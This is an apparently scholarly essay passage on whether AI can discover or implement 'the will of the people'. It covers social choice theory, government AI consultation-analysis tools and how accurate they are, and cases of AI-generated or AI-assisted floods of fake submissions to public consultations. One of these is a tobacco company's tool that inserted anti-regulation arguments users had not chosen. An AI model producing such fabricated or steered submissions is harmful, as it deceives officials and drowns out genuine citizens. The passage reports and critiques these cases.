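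British constitutional law has a principle similar to his. Richard Ekins explains in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom* that Parliament may enact any law except one that binds its successors. This limit keeps each new Parliament free to change the law, so even a system that relies on changeable rules may need a rule that stays fixed.

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg has made the fullest modern case against fixing rules in place. Entrenchment usually means making rules hard to amend, but in the introduction to *Democracy and Legal Change*, Schwartzberg (2007) uses the word for the extreme case, irrevocable laws. She points out that democrats since ancient Athens have taken pride in changing their laws, but have also repeatedly tried to stop themselves from doing so. In her conclusion, she draws four defences of flexible law from history. The Athenians valued innovation,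 seventeenth-century English parliamentarians treated changing the law as a deliberate legislative activity, and the American founders wanted room to correct human error. The fourth defence, from the postwar period, is that citizens should keep debating the basic terms they live under.

Schwartzberg's argument from error is probably the most persuasive. Lawmakers who entrench a rule have to assume they will not turn out to be wrong about it, and citizens may come to see the rule and its framers as infallible. She adds that much of what lawmakers have entrenched was self-serving or plainly unjust. Article V of the US Constitution, for example, barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress stop the import of enslaved people. She also doubts that entrenchment prevents change. She thinks that at best it moves change from legislatures to courts, where judges reinterpret text that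 cannot be amended. Corey Brettschneider's 2008 review of the book highlights another of her worries, that putting crucial issues beyond debate deadens democratic participation.

Yet Schwartzberg's own history gives a good reason to entrench some laws. In *Athenian Democracy and Legal Change* (2004), she finds that the Athenians made certain laws immutable because their fondness for innovation made them difficult allies. People who can change any law at any time have trouble making credible promises. Her case is much stronger against rules that nobody can amend than against rules that need a two-thirds vote. The philosopher Peter Suber describes the trade-off in *Amendment*: a constitution that no one can lawfully change invites revolution as circumstances change, while one that is too easy to change can fall to a passing enthusiasm.

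### Why losers have a reason to wait

People who lose a vote have to live with a rule they opposed. Why should they? The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), answers with a deliberately bare model in which a coin toss selects the government. The winners take a share *x* of the benefits of power, more than half, and the losers take the rest until the next toss. The losers expect to receive

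$$D_L = (1-x) + V_L(1-e,\,x)$$

where *e* is the incumbents' chance of winning the next toss and *V* is the present value of everything after the current term. They comply if this total exceeds what they would expect from a violent conflict. The winners make a matching calculation when they decide whether to hold the next toss.

An invented example shows how *e* affects the losers' choice between accepting defeat and rebelling. Suppose a term is worth 70 to the winners and 30 to the losers, and each future term counts for 80 per cent as much as the one before. If every later election is a fair coin toss, the losers get 30 now and can expect an average of 50 in each later term, for a discounted total of 230. If the incumbents can never lose, the losers get 30 every term, for a total of 150. Losers who expect a rebellion to be worth 180 would therefore do better to accept defeat in the first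 case and to rebel in the second.

Przeworski's model concerns governments, but the same calculation applies to single rules. If a council locks in a congestion charge for thirty years, opponents who win the next election get the same payoff on that issue as if they had lost.

Przeworski finds that real democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. National income mattered far more than either factor, so this evidence gives the model only modest support.

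The argument also explains less about legitimacy than it might seem to. Przeworski asks why people with guns obey people without them, and he rejects the idea that taking part in a vote creates a duty to accept the result. He thinks a vote shows each side how a fight would probably go, which gives losers a prudent reason to comply but not a moral one.

One moral reason for keeping rules changeable concerns the losers' standing rather than their payoffs. Someone who loses under majority rule keeps the same power as everyone else to reverse the decision, so her defeat does not place her permanently below the winners. McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, goes further and argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other system, because it makes unfavourable outcomes easiest to overturn.

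In a council of 60 with blocs of 25, 20 and 15 members, a simple majority needs 31 votes, so any two blocs can change the charge together, and the smallest bloc is as useful a partner as the others. If a change needs three-quarters, or 45 votes, only the two larger blocs together can pass it. The 15 members can then neither help pass a change nor block one. A higher threshold would help them only if it gave them a veto and they wanted to keep the existing law.

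None of this does much for a minority that always loses. A language group that makes up a tenth of the population may never be on the winning side.

### Constitutional rights

Countries protect rights from ordinary majorities partly because of permanent minorities. This seems to contradict the claim that legitimacy depends on being able to change the rules, since that claim would make a bill of rights suspect if a majority could not repeal it.

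Protecting some rights from majorities is compatible with being able to change the rules, because people need those rights to change them. Democracy Web's educational guide *Majority Rule* explains that a minority must be able to seek wider support and become the majority, so no majority can make its rule permanent. Freedom of speech, freedom of assembly and the vote all serve this purpose. If a majority abolished elections, later majorities could not vote to restore them. Preventing this removes one option from the people now in power but preserves many for those who come after them. This also suggests an answer to a puzzle Suber raises in *The Dilemma*, which is whether rules of change can authorise their own replacement by something inconsistent with them. Whether or not the law permits this, a majority that uses its power to change the rules to prevent any further change destroys the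 losers' reason for accepting its decisions.

Freedom from torture is different, because a country could torture suspected terrorists, still hold fair elections and reverse the policy at the next one. The reason to entrench a ban is that torture is a terrible wrong, and no one should have to wait for an election to be safe from it. After the Nazi period, Germany went further than most countries by adopting a Basic Law that forbids amendments affecting the principle of human dignity. Schwartzberg finds such choices understandable after tragic experiences, though she doubts that entrenchment will save people from their worst impulses. She may be right, but the case for the ban does not depend on how often people can revise it. The ability to change a rule is therefore only one reason for people to accept it, and justice sometimes matters more.

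This defence should not extend to every barrier against majorities. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue for strong protections, but as few as possible. They contrast the US Bill of Rights, which protects individuals, with the Senate filibuster, which protects the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights. For example, a senator who loses a vote on taxes has suffered an ordinary defeat rather than a violation of rights.

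### Central banks

Independent central banks are a harder test, because nobody has a right to a particular interest rate. The usual case for independence is that a promise of low inflation is easier to believe when politicians cannot break it at will. A government that faces an election may want to cut rates for a quick boost and deal with the inflation later. Firms and unions know this, so they raise prices and wages in advance. Athens had much the same difficulty getting its allies to believe its promises.

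Voters can usually still change an independent central bank's mandate, if only indirectly. In Britain, the Treasury sets the inflation target, the Bank of England sets the interest rate to meet it, and Parliament can amend the statute that divides the work between them. Voters cannot change this month's rate, but they can elect a Parliament that changes what the rate is for or who sets it. The European Central Bank's mandate is set by treaty and is much harder for voters to change. People may accept the ECB because its results are good, but if legitimacy depends on being able to change the rules, its claim to authority over them is weaker than the Bank of England's.

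Central banks are a good precedent for automating policy on narrow tasks, where elected politicians have fixed the aim and anyone can check whether the institution has met it. Controlling inflation comes close to this, although a rate rise still helps savers at the expense of people with mortgages. Setting a congestion charge means weighing delay against pollution and hardship, with no agreed weights, so the council would be delegating much more judgement and would need an easier way to take it back.

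### What an accountable procedure needs

A legal power to change a rule can be worthless in several ways. A procedure for revising rules is accountable only if it meets six conditions, which together guard against all of them.

1. People can find out what the rule is, who can change it and how. Hart's sheep could not, and Lazar's publicity requirement rules out such a system.
2. Citizens decide, or people whom citizens can remove from office do. Przeworski makes this the definition of democracy in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*: people must be free to choose governments and to remove them.
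3. Those who lost the last vote keep the rights they need to win the next one.
4. Someone identifiable has to respond to a serious demand for change and give reasons, including reasons for a refusal.
5. Any extra barrier, such as a two-thirds vote or a fixed term, has a public justification that is stronger the higher the barrier is. Except where the barrier protects basic rights or the procedure itself, people can also vote to lower it.
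6. A successful vote changes what happens to people, soon enough and cheaply enough to be worth winning.

Constitutions and statutes can formally secure the first five conditions, but the sixth depends mostly on practical power, which can shrink while the law stays the same. Imagine the city ten years after it adopted its pricing software. A majority of the council can still repeal the charge in any month. But the engineers who once set prices by hand have retired, the contractor owns the traffic data, the bus budget relies on the income, and nobody on the staff can predict the effects of a different price. Jefferson's list of impediments included bribery and faction, and a modern list would have to include lost expertise. AI can also increase people's practical power to change the rules, as it did in Estonia, where a citizen's home-made tool exposed the error in the gambling tax.

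Ten years without a repeal would not show which of these has happened, because residents may like the charge. Past attempts to change it would be more informative, including how long each took, what it cost and why it failed. The council could also switch the software off for a month and see whether its own staff can run the charge.

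## Is there a will of the people that a machine could find?

The case for accountable procedures would be weaker if a machine could find out what the people want without such procedures. If the people already want something definite before anyone asks, an election is a slow, crude way to measure it, and a better instrument could replace it. But if the people have no common will until they have argued and voted, there is nothing for the machine to measure before then. Isaac Asimov described such a machine in his 1955 story *Franchise*, cited in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025). A computer called Multivac picks one "voter of the year", interviews that person briefly and decides who should run the country.

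### Rousseau's general will

Rousseau thought that a people has a will that its votes can fail to express. In *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, he distinguishes the "will of all", the sum of what citizens want for themselves, from the "general will", which considers only the common interest. He says the general will is what remains after we remove "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another" from everyone's private wills.

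In the city with the congestion charge, each resident might want an exemption for their own street and none for any other. Everyone else opposes each of these wishes, so they cancel out. The residents also all want cleaner air, and that wish remains because no one opposes it.

Rousseau expected this to work only if citizens have adequate information, do not communicate with one another and do not form factions. Once they form factions, he says, there are only as many votes as there are factions. The ban on communication makes more sense if the aim is to keep people's mistakes independent, so that they cancel too. (Condorcet's jury theorem later gave conditions under which a majority is likelier to be right than any one voter.)

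A machine seems suited to this, since it could question every resident in private and give no faction extra weight. Revel and Pénigaud notice the resemblance but leave open whether it would hold in practice. One difficulty is that the machine would have to distinguish private wishes from public ones. A shopkeeper who opposes the charge may fear for her own takings, or she may believe the whole centre will decline. Adding up what people want gives the will of all, and to filter out the private part the machine would need its own standard for the common interest.

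*The will of all*, a University of Waterloo lecture, describes the general will as a fact about the common interest that most people may not know. On this view, a machine could find it without asking anyone, by studying air quality, bus routes and incomes. But expert knowledge does not give anyone the authority to set a charge, and Rousseau's objection to handing over future decisions would also apply to letting a machine make law. Nor could anyone check the machine's answer, because no one has independent access to the general will.

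### Condorcet's cycle

Another approach is to start with what individuals prefer and check whether their preferences add up to a collective one. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet found that they may not. Suppose three councillors must spend the revenue from the charge on buses, road repairs or a tax cut.

| | Councillor 1 | Councillor 2 | Councillor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Buses | Repairs | Tax cut |
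| Second choice | Repairs | Tax cut | Buses |
| Third choice | Tax cut | Buses | Repairs |

Councillors 1 and 3 prefer buses to repairs. Councillors 1 and 2 prefer repairs to a tax cut. Councillors 2 and 3 prefer a tax cut to buses. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. More data would not help, because even if a machine knew all three rankings perfectly, a majority would prefer another option to whatever it chose.

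The order of voting then decides the result. If the council first votes between buses and repairs, buses win and then lose to the tax cut. If it starts with repairs against the tax cut, repairs win and then lose to buses. Whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three results, as long as the others vote sincerely. In the first case, Councillor 1 can prevent the tax cut by voting for repairs in the opening round, which gets her second choice instead of her third.

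### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem goes beyond pairwise voting. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and produce one collective ranking without cycles. He asked for four things:

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third.
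- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) reports recent proofs that his theorem formally generalises Condorcet's paradox.

In practice, people choose which condition to give up. The Borda count, for example, gives up the third. It awards each option more points the higher a voter ranks it, and the highest total wins. In an example from *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006), five members of a business school and four teetotal theologians must agree on one drink for a reception. When beer is the only alcoholic drink on a list of six, coffee beats beer by 40 points to 25. The organiser then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka, and beer beats coffee by 61 to 56, although nobody has changed their mind about beer or coffee. Similarly, an AI system that drew up the options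 for a Borda vote could change the winner by adding options that had no chance of winning themselves.

Arrow's conditions assume that the voting rule uses only rankings. A machine that read thousands of residents' letters might also estimate how strongly each person feels, which could break a tie between majorities. It would need a common scale to compare one person's feelings with another's, and the choice of scale is contentious. Dowding's more basic objection is that strength of feeling is only one consideration. Even if the business school's members were alcoholics whose craving exceeded the theologians' displeasure, most of us would still want the theologians to have something to drink. Weighing strength of feeling against other considerations is a legislative judgement.

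### The discursive dilemma

People's judgements, like their preferences, can fail to combine into a consistent group view. Suppose three legislators agree that they should enact a measure if and only if it is both affordable and effective.

| | Affordable? | Effective? | Enact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legislator B | Yes | No | No |
| Legislator C | No | Yes | No |
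| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each legislator's views are consistent. An AI system that aggregates votes on the premises finds majorities for "affordable" and "effective", concludes that the law should pass, and enacts it. A system that aggregates votes on the conclusion finds a two-to-one majority against the law and rejects it. Both systems have the same information, and neither has made an error.

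*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001) calls this the discursive dilemma and proves that no systematic method can avoid it in general while accepting any consistent judgements and treating all members alike. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the problem disappears if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The three legislators cannot be lined up this way, because A alone says yes to enactment but agrees with B on one premise and with C on the other.

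Ordinary legislatures vote on the conclusion. This leaves the majority that rejects the measure with no shared reason to give the public. Still, it seems the better default for making law, because the premise-based system would enact a measure that two of the three legislators judged wrong to enact, based on an argument that only one of them accepts.

A machine could make a similar mistake by building a bill from the most popular version of each clause. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) discusses a case with five voters and three yes-or-no issues, in which two voters say yes to everything and the other three each say yes to one issue, a different one each. Every issue gets three yes votes, but the other three voters each disagree with two of the resulting bill's three clauses, so it loses by three votes to two. A council that asked software to poll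 residents clause by clause could end up with a by-law that most of them opposed.

### Riker against Mackie

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker concluded from these results that "the will of the people" has no determinate content. By "populism" he meant the view that policy should be what the people, as a body, want. In words quoted by Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". Dowding separates two arguments in Riker's book. The first is that reasonable voting rules can give different results from the same preferences, so a result reflects the rule as well as the voters. The second is that agenda-setting or tactical voting may have shaped any given result, and we cannot tell which results were affected.

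Riker still valued elections, because they let voters remove bad officials. On his view, an AI system could not find the will of the people, however good its data, because there is none to find. All that would matter to him is that voters can dismiss whoever acts on the system's advice.

Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003), the fullest reply, argues that cycles are rare in practice. By Dowding's account, Riker's school had found only a dozen or so historical cases of agenda manipulation, and Mackie re-examined all of them. He argued that in each case the manipulation had not happened or the evidence for it was very weak.

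Newer data mostly support Mackie on elections. If every possible tally of votes were equally likely, a large electorate choosing among three options would have no Condorcet winner one time in sixteen, according to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012). In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined 1,936 ranked elections, most of them for public office in the United States, Scotland and Australia, and found that only 16, or 0.8 per cent, had no Condorcet winner. One was the 2022 race for a school board seat in Oakland, California. Head to head, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

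How often a Condorcet winner exists depends heavily on who is voting and what the options are. About 74 per cent of the 22,309 online polls in Todd and Volić's data had one. Across the more varied contests in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86 per cent had a clear Condorcet winner, but only 37 per cent of the city rankings did.

Riker's first argument, however, does not depend on cycles. Todd and Volić also discuss the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Andy Montroll would have beaten each rival head to head. Kurt Wright had the most first choices, so he would have won under the usual American system. Bob Kiss won because the city used instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round and transfers that candidate's votes. The same ballots thus gave three winners under three respectable rules. Even with every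 ballot, a machine could not have determined which candidate Burlington wanted without first choosing a rule.

Ingham has a different objection to Mackie, which matters more for legislation. Elections offer a handful of candidates, whereas a law often sets several quantities at once. If the only question is the price of the charge, and each resident likes a price less the further it is from their favourite, then the median favourite is always a Condorcet winner. A machine that knew everyone's favourite price could report it. When a law sets two or more quantities, a Condorcet winner almost never exists under the same assumption about preferences.

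To see why, suppose three districts of equal size are dividing €9 million of revenue, and each wants as much as it can get. An equal split gives each €3 million, but two of them would prefer to take €4 million each and leave €1 million for the third. The third can then offer one of those two €5 million and keep €4 million for itself. Whatever the division, some majority would prefer another. Real councils still settle on a budget, and Mackie cites laboratory groups that settled too. Ingham replies that a group can stop bargaining while a majority still prefers something else.

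Some theorists hope that discussion would remove cycles by getting people to see their disagreement along a single line, such as left to right. Ingham describes an experiment by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues in which discussion moved people's preferences that way. But the participants' preferences supported a Condorcet winner before the discussion began, so the experiment does not show that discussion removes cycles.

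Riker goes too far when he infers from some indeterminate results that all results are meaningless. If 80 per cent of residents want to repeal a charge and the only alternative is to keep it, every ordinary voting rule gives the same answer. Ingham opens with such a case, in which Spain supported the invasion of Iraq although a large majority opposed it. So a machine could sometimes report truthfully that the people oppose something, but its claim would be much weaker if it named one budget as the one they want.

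Better prediction also creates a danger that Mackie's historical cases could not show. Mackie points out that an agenda-setter needs a good idea of what others prefer, which counts against Riker, who held that votes cannot reveal those preferences. But an AI system that predicted every councillor's ranking would supply this knowledge, and whoever controlled both the system and the order of votes could use it to steer the outcome.

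### A will that people make

On the procedural view, deliberation and voting create the popular will, so there is none to find beforehand. Thomas Hobbes held a version of this view. As Ingham explains, he thought that the will of a democratic people is whatever a majority of its assembly enacts, and that outside the assembly the citizens are only a "crowd" with no will. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives more weight to debate. In Revel and Pénigaud's summary, informal discussion in cafés, unions and newspapers brings out problems and reasons. Parliaments, courts and agencies then turn public opinion into binding decisions, which they must justify and citizens can reopen.

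Revel and Pénigaud argue that the collective will has no form independent of a procedure, partly because the way we ask people affects what they want. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public vote makes them answer for their choice. The two can give different results, and neither shows what people wanted independently of the vote. They would therefore use AI summaries of opinion to help citizens understand one another and reconsider their views, but never as binding decisions. They also worry that an authority claiming to embody the people's will perfectly could use that claim to silence opponents, who would seem to be resisting what they themselves want.

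If procedures make the will of the people, it seems a people could adopt an AI system as its procedure. Revel and Pénigaud object that "one person, one vote" makes equality visible, whereas nobody can verify that a language model has given each contribution equal weight. That objection depends on the technology and might not last. Ingham's account of direct democracy suggests a more lasting one. In an assembly, the members of any majority can block a proposal by voting against it. People whose wishes a machine infers from data cannot do this, and can only hope that it detects their objection. If they can vote down what it proposes, their vote authorises the law, rather than the machine.

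The procedural view has trouble with elections, as Ingham's "class rule" example shows. Anyone in the country may stand for office, but only members of a privileged class do, and they all favour the same policies, which everyone else rejects. Voters can remove any official, but the replacement will favour those policies too. The procedure is fair, yet the citizens have no control over policy. Explaining what is wrong with this requires some standard of responsiveness to what people want, which brings back the problem of adding up preferences. Ingham concludes that direct democracy survives Riker's attack better than the elections Riker defends do.

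A modest standard may be enough. If a large majority has wanted a particular change for years, under every common way of counting, officials who refuse it owe the public an explanation. Ingham would point out that even very large majorities can form cycles, so the standard won't settle every case. An AI system could help apply it by showing officials and voters where every common counting method gives the same result.

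### Who chooses the rule?

Where the counting method does make a difference, somebody has to choose it, and a language model will often do so without mentioning it. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus to recommend one of five options to two people who had rated them all. In the main test cases, two standard rules disagreed. One picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest, to protect the less satisfied person. In one case the ratings were:

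| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The first rule picks C and the second picks D. When the users told the models to choose a reasonable method, GPT and Qwen recommended C, and Claude recommended D.

The same disagreement appeared across 1,200 such cases, half with random ratings and half with real film ratings. When the models were left to choose the method, Claude picked the option with the highest total in 40.5 per cent of the cases with real film ratings, GPT in 58.3 per cent and Qwen in 86.0 per cent. All three applied either rule without error when told which to use. They gave a single recommendation at least 93 per cent of the time when nobody mentioned a method, but almost always set out the alternatives and asked when users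 said they would choose the method themselves. Choosing a film for two people is very different from legislating, but a city that asks a model "what do residents want?" also leaves the choice of method to the model.

Developers already made a choice of this kind when they trained the model, and no resident of the city voted on it. They collect many people's judgements about which of two answers is better and combine them into a single score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this step a "hidden ballot box" and likens a common version of it to the Borda count, which is similarly vulnerable to near-duplicate options.

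The council can take the choice back by telling the software which rule to use. But to choose that rule by vote, it already needs a voting rule, and no theorem supplies a neutral one. In practice, councils start from a standing rule that everyone knows and can amend, such as a simple majority. A sensible council would choose the software's rule before anyone knows which outcome it favours, and would require a warning whenever another common rule would give a different result. In Du's example, the warning would take one sentence: option C has the highest total, but D leaves neither person with a rating below 4.

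## How well can AI systems report what citizens want?

A council that has chosen a counting rule still needs to find out what residents want. Residents write letters, answer questionnaires and sign petitions about the congestion charge, and an AI system can use this material in three ways. It can summarise what people wrote, look for statements that many of them would endorse, or predict how each of them would vote. Governments already use AI for summaries on a large scale and have measured how well it works. The other two uses are still mostly research projects, and there is less evidence that they work.

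### Summarising

The British government holds about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, the government unit that built the Consult tool to analyse these responses, explains how it works in *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Consult first groups the answers to each question by topic and proposes a list of themes. For a consultation on a congestion charge, these might include "cleaner air", "cost to low-paid drivers" and "exempt night workers". Officials who know the policy add, edit or delete themes. A language model then tags every response with the themes it finds there. A dashboard shows officials how often each theme came up and lets them open the original responses.

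Consult's best-known job was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales in 2025. The tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives these figures and also credits Consult with speeding up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Twenty-two hours is about a second and a half per response, so the experts can have checked only a small part of the sorting.

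Of the 50,114 responses counted by the Independent Water Commission (2025), 48,345, or 96 per cent, came through four campaigns organised by groups such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage, and 1,605 came through the commission's official website. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups one by one, which was reasonable because these were detailed and did not follow the questionnaire. But a swimmer who had fallen ill, unlike a water company, had no assurance that a person would read their response.

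The fullest test of Consult's accuracy used a consultation on disability benefits by the Department for Work and Pensions. The Incubator for AI had 125 people check the themes that Consult had attached to 87,738 responses, and measured the agreement with an F1 score. This combines precision, the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found:

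$$F_1 = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{precision}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{recall}}}$$

Suppose a resident writes to complain about the cost of the charge and praise the cleaner air, and Consult identifies only the cost. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67 out of a possible 1.

Consult's agreement with a single reviewer averaged 0.816, whereas agreement between two reviewers who checked the same responses averaged only 0.710. The reviewers' corrections moved the common themes by an average of half a place in the frequency ranking. Other evaluations produced similar scores. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.76 for a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and the UK government reports 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts for the water review.

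The method favoured Consult in both tests where it appeared to do better than people. In the benefits test, reviewers saw Consult's answer before they gave their own, and they typically spent 19 seconds on a response. Even careful reviewers would then agree with Consult more often than with each other. If two reviewers each correct 20 per cent of Consult's answers, with no overlap, each agrees with Consult 80 per cent of the time, but they agree with each other only 60 per cent of the time, because they differ wherever either made a correction. The water review has a similar problem, because Consult could match either of two expert groups, while each group could match only the other. The government reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time.

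A fairer test compares a tool's answers with those of people who haven't seen them. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports such a test of a different tool, which the department developed with the Alan Turing Institute. In this blind test, CAT scored 0.75 for attaching themes to responses and found about 75 per cent of the themes that human analysts had found. When officials corrected its work on live consultations, the figures were 0.93 and 90 per cent. The two tests used different questions, so the reviewers' exposure to CAT's answers may not explain the whole gap. Still, the blind figures are a better guide to what the software can do alone. They are respectable, since human analysts often disagree too, but somebody still needs to look for the quarter of themes that CAT misses.

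Consult's weakest result was on campaign responses, which made up nearly all of the water review. In the benefits consultation, two people reviewed each campaign response. Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, and they scored only 0.48 against each other. In a later round with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls the results "sufficiently encouraging", which seems generous because there is no explanation in the evaluation for so large a rise on the same kind of text. Experts may have clarified the themes between the rounds, as they did for the main consultation, or the second set of reviewers may have made fewer changes.

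### What a summary leaves out

An average score can also hide errors about small groups. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, warn that language models summarise frequent points well but tend to miss outliers, such as one brilliant idea or a few people who explain how a policy would seriously harm them. In the city, the night-shift hospital staff could be such a group. Lazar and Manuali surveyed the research in mid-2024, and today's models handle long documents much better, but the published tests could miss this failure even in a new model. The Incubator excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses from its ranking test. On a question with 5,000 responses, that could exclude a theme raised by 249 people. The Incubator checked for bias by one characteristic, disability, and found no meaningful difference.

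The Department for Transport's tool searches for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights", as well as the main ones. Department staff also read a random sample of responses before they approve the list of themes. A random sample is a good way to catch a common theme that the software missed, but it will often miss one that only a handful of people raised.

Lazar and Manuali think a machine should meet a higher standard than a human summariser. A department can hold an official accountable for a bad summary, and the biases of many officials partly cancel out. One model used in hundreds of consultations could make the same mistake in all of them. The UK government announced in May 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations. Officials would not read every response, but they would always review the themes and the sorting. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society,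 which studies the British parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still need to check the machine's themes, and that government should disclose when and how it uses AI. Publishing the responses, with names removed and themes attached, would let outsiders do some of that checking.

### Flooded consultations

Even a perfect summary misleads officials if the responses do not come from the people they seem to come from. Consult ranks themes by how many responses mention them, so a group that submits enough responses can push its theme to the top even when the software counts correctly.

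A British consultation on smoking and vaping in October 2023 shows how much fraudulent submissions can distort results. It received 118,756 submissions, and officials removed 90,835 of them as fraudulent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*. All but two of the removed submissions chose the same multiple-choice answer, which opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Of the remaining responses, 79.6 per cent supported restrictions. If officials had counted every submission, support would have appeared to be about 19 per cent.

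A simple script can tick the same box 90,000 times, so the fakes may not have required AI, although the article attributes them to it. Officials noticed the fakes because they arrived in rapid bursts from a small cluster of internet addresses and repeated the same wording. A language model could easily vary the wording, so future fakes may be harder to spot.

In California, a comment campaign seems to have reached decision-makers before anyone questioned it. Government Technology carried a Los Angeles Times investigation into more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances, all generated through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI. The air-quality board rejected the plan 7 to 5 in June 2025. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. When staff contacted a sample of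 the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency or known about the messages, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026), a statement from environmental groups that want a criminal investigation. Nobody has established how many of the other senders would say the same, or whether the comments changed any board member's vote.

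A dispute over European tobacco rules is harder to judge, because many of the people involved may have agreed with what they sent. Philip Morris put up posters in tobacco shops with codes that customers could scan to reach an AI tool that helped them respond to the European Commission. Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*, reports that two Dutch outlets, Pointer and NOS, traced about 30 per cent of all responses to the company. The scale is uncertain, because 30 per cent of the nearly 90,000 responses would be about 27,000, whereas DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* describes "hundreds" of fake citizen responses.

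Philip Morris says that it was making participation easier. This defence has some merit, since the environmental groups in the water review also gave their supporters ready-made ways to respond, and a smoker who dislikes a new rule is entitled to help with saying so. But *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, a Génération Sans Tabac article by a campaign group, reports that the tool offered users eleven "important aspects" to choose from, only one of which favoured stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool went beyond helping users respond and added arguments against regulation that they had not selected.

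Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for such surges across government. They define agentic flooding as an increase in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that seriously strains a service. They found 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions, including consultations on British local plans, German environmental assessments and Japan's energy strategy. Officials attributed the surge to AI in 58 of these cases, but the method cannot show that AI was the cause, and officials with a backlog may have an incentive to blame AI. In almost every case, people used a language model to write text and then submitted it by hand, so agents that complete the whole process could produce much larger surges.

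Governments can respond by making it harder to submit, with fees, limits or in-person requirements, or by increasing their capacity to process submissions. Schmitz and colleagues note that barriers are quicker to introduce but also keep out people with a genuine claim. Schmitz suggested to Stokel-Walker that each citizen should get to say one thing. Combined with a digital identity check, this would stop bots and most impersonation, but a company could still write each customer's submission.

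Identity checks also cannot make a consultation representative, because the people who respond are those who care most or whom a campaign has reached. Officials who want to know how many residents support the charge should ask a random sample. A consultation is better for finding out what officials have overlooked, and one letter from a hospital cleaner with no night bus is as useful for that as 20,000 copies of the same complaint. Officials using a tool that ranks themes by frequency should therefore mostly ignore the counts, but the tool also helps them find the letters they ought to read.

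### Aggregating

Some researchers use language models to write statements that no participant has proposed. Lazar and Manuali consider Generative Social Choice, by Fish and colleagues, the most rigorous example. Participants first contribute statements, say how much they support them and answer further questions about their values. GPT-4 then writes new statements that it predicts will attract more support than the existing ones. It also predicts how each participant would rate any statement, including those nobody has seen yet.

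Fish and colleagues' system is meant to produce a short list of statements that represents participants in proportion to their numbers. In a list of five, a group making up a fifth of the participants must not go unrepresented if its members would all strongly support the same statement. Fish and colleagues checked the system's predictions by showing participants the finished list. On abortion policy, 84 per cent said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

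That is a good result for a system that describes opinion, but making a law is a different task. One statement on the list could call for a near-total ban on abortion and another for no restrictions, and supporters of each could rate their own as excellent. The legislature would know accurately what each camp thinks, but it would still have to choose between the two positions.

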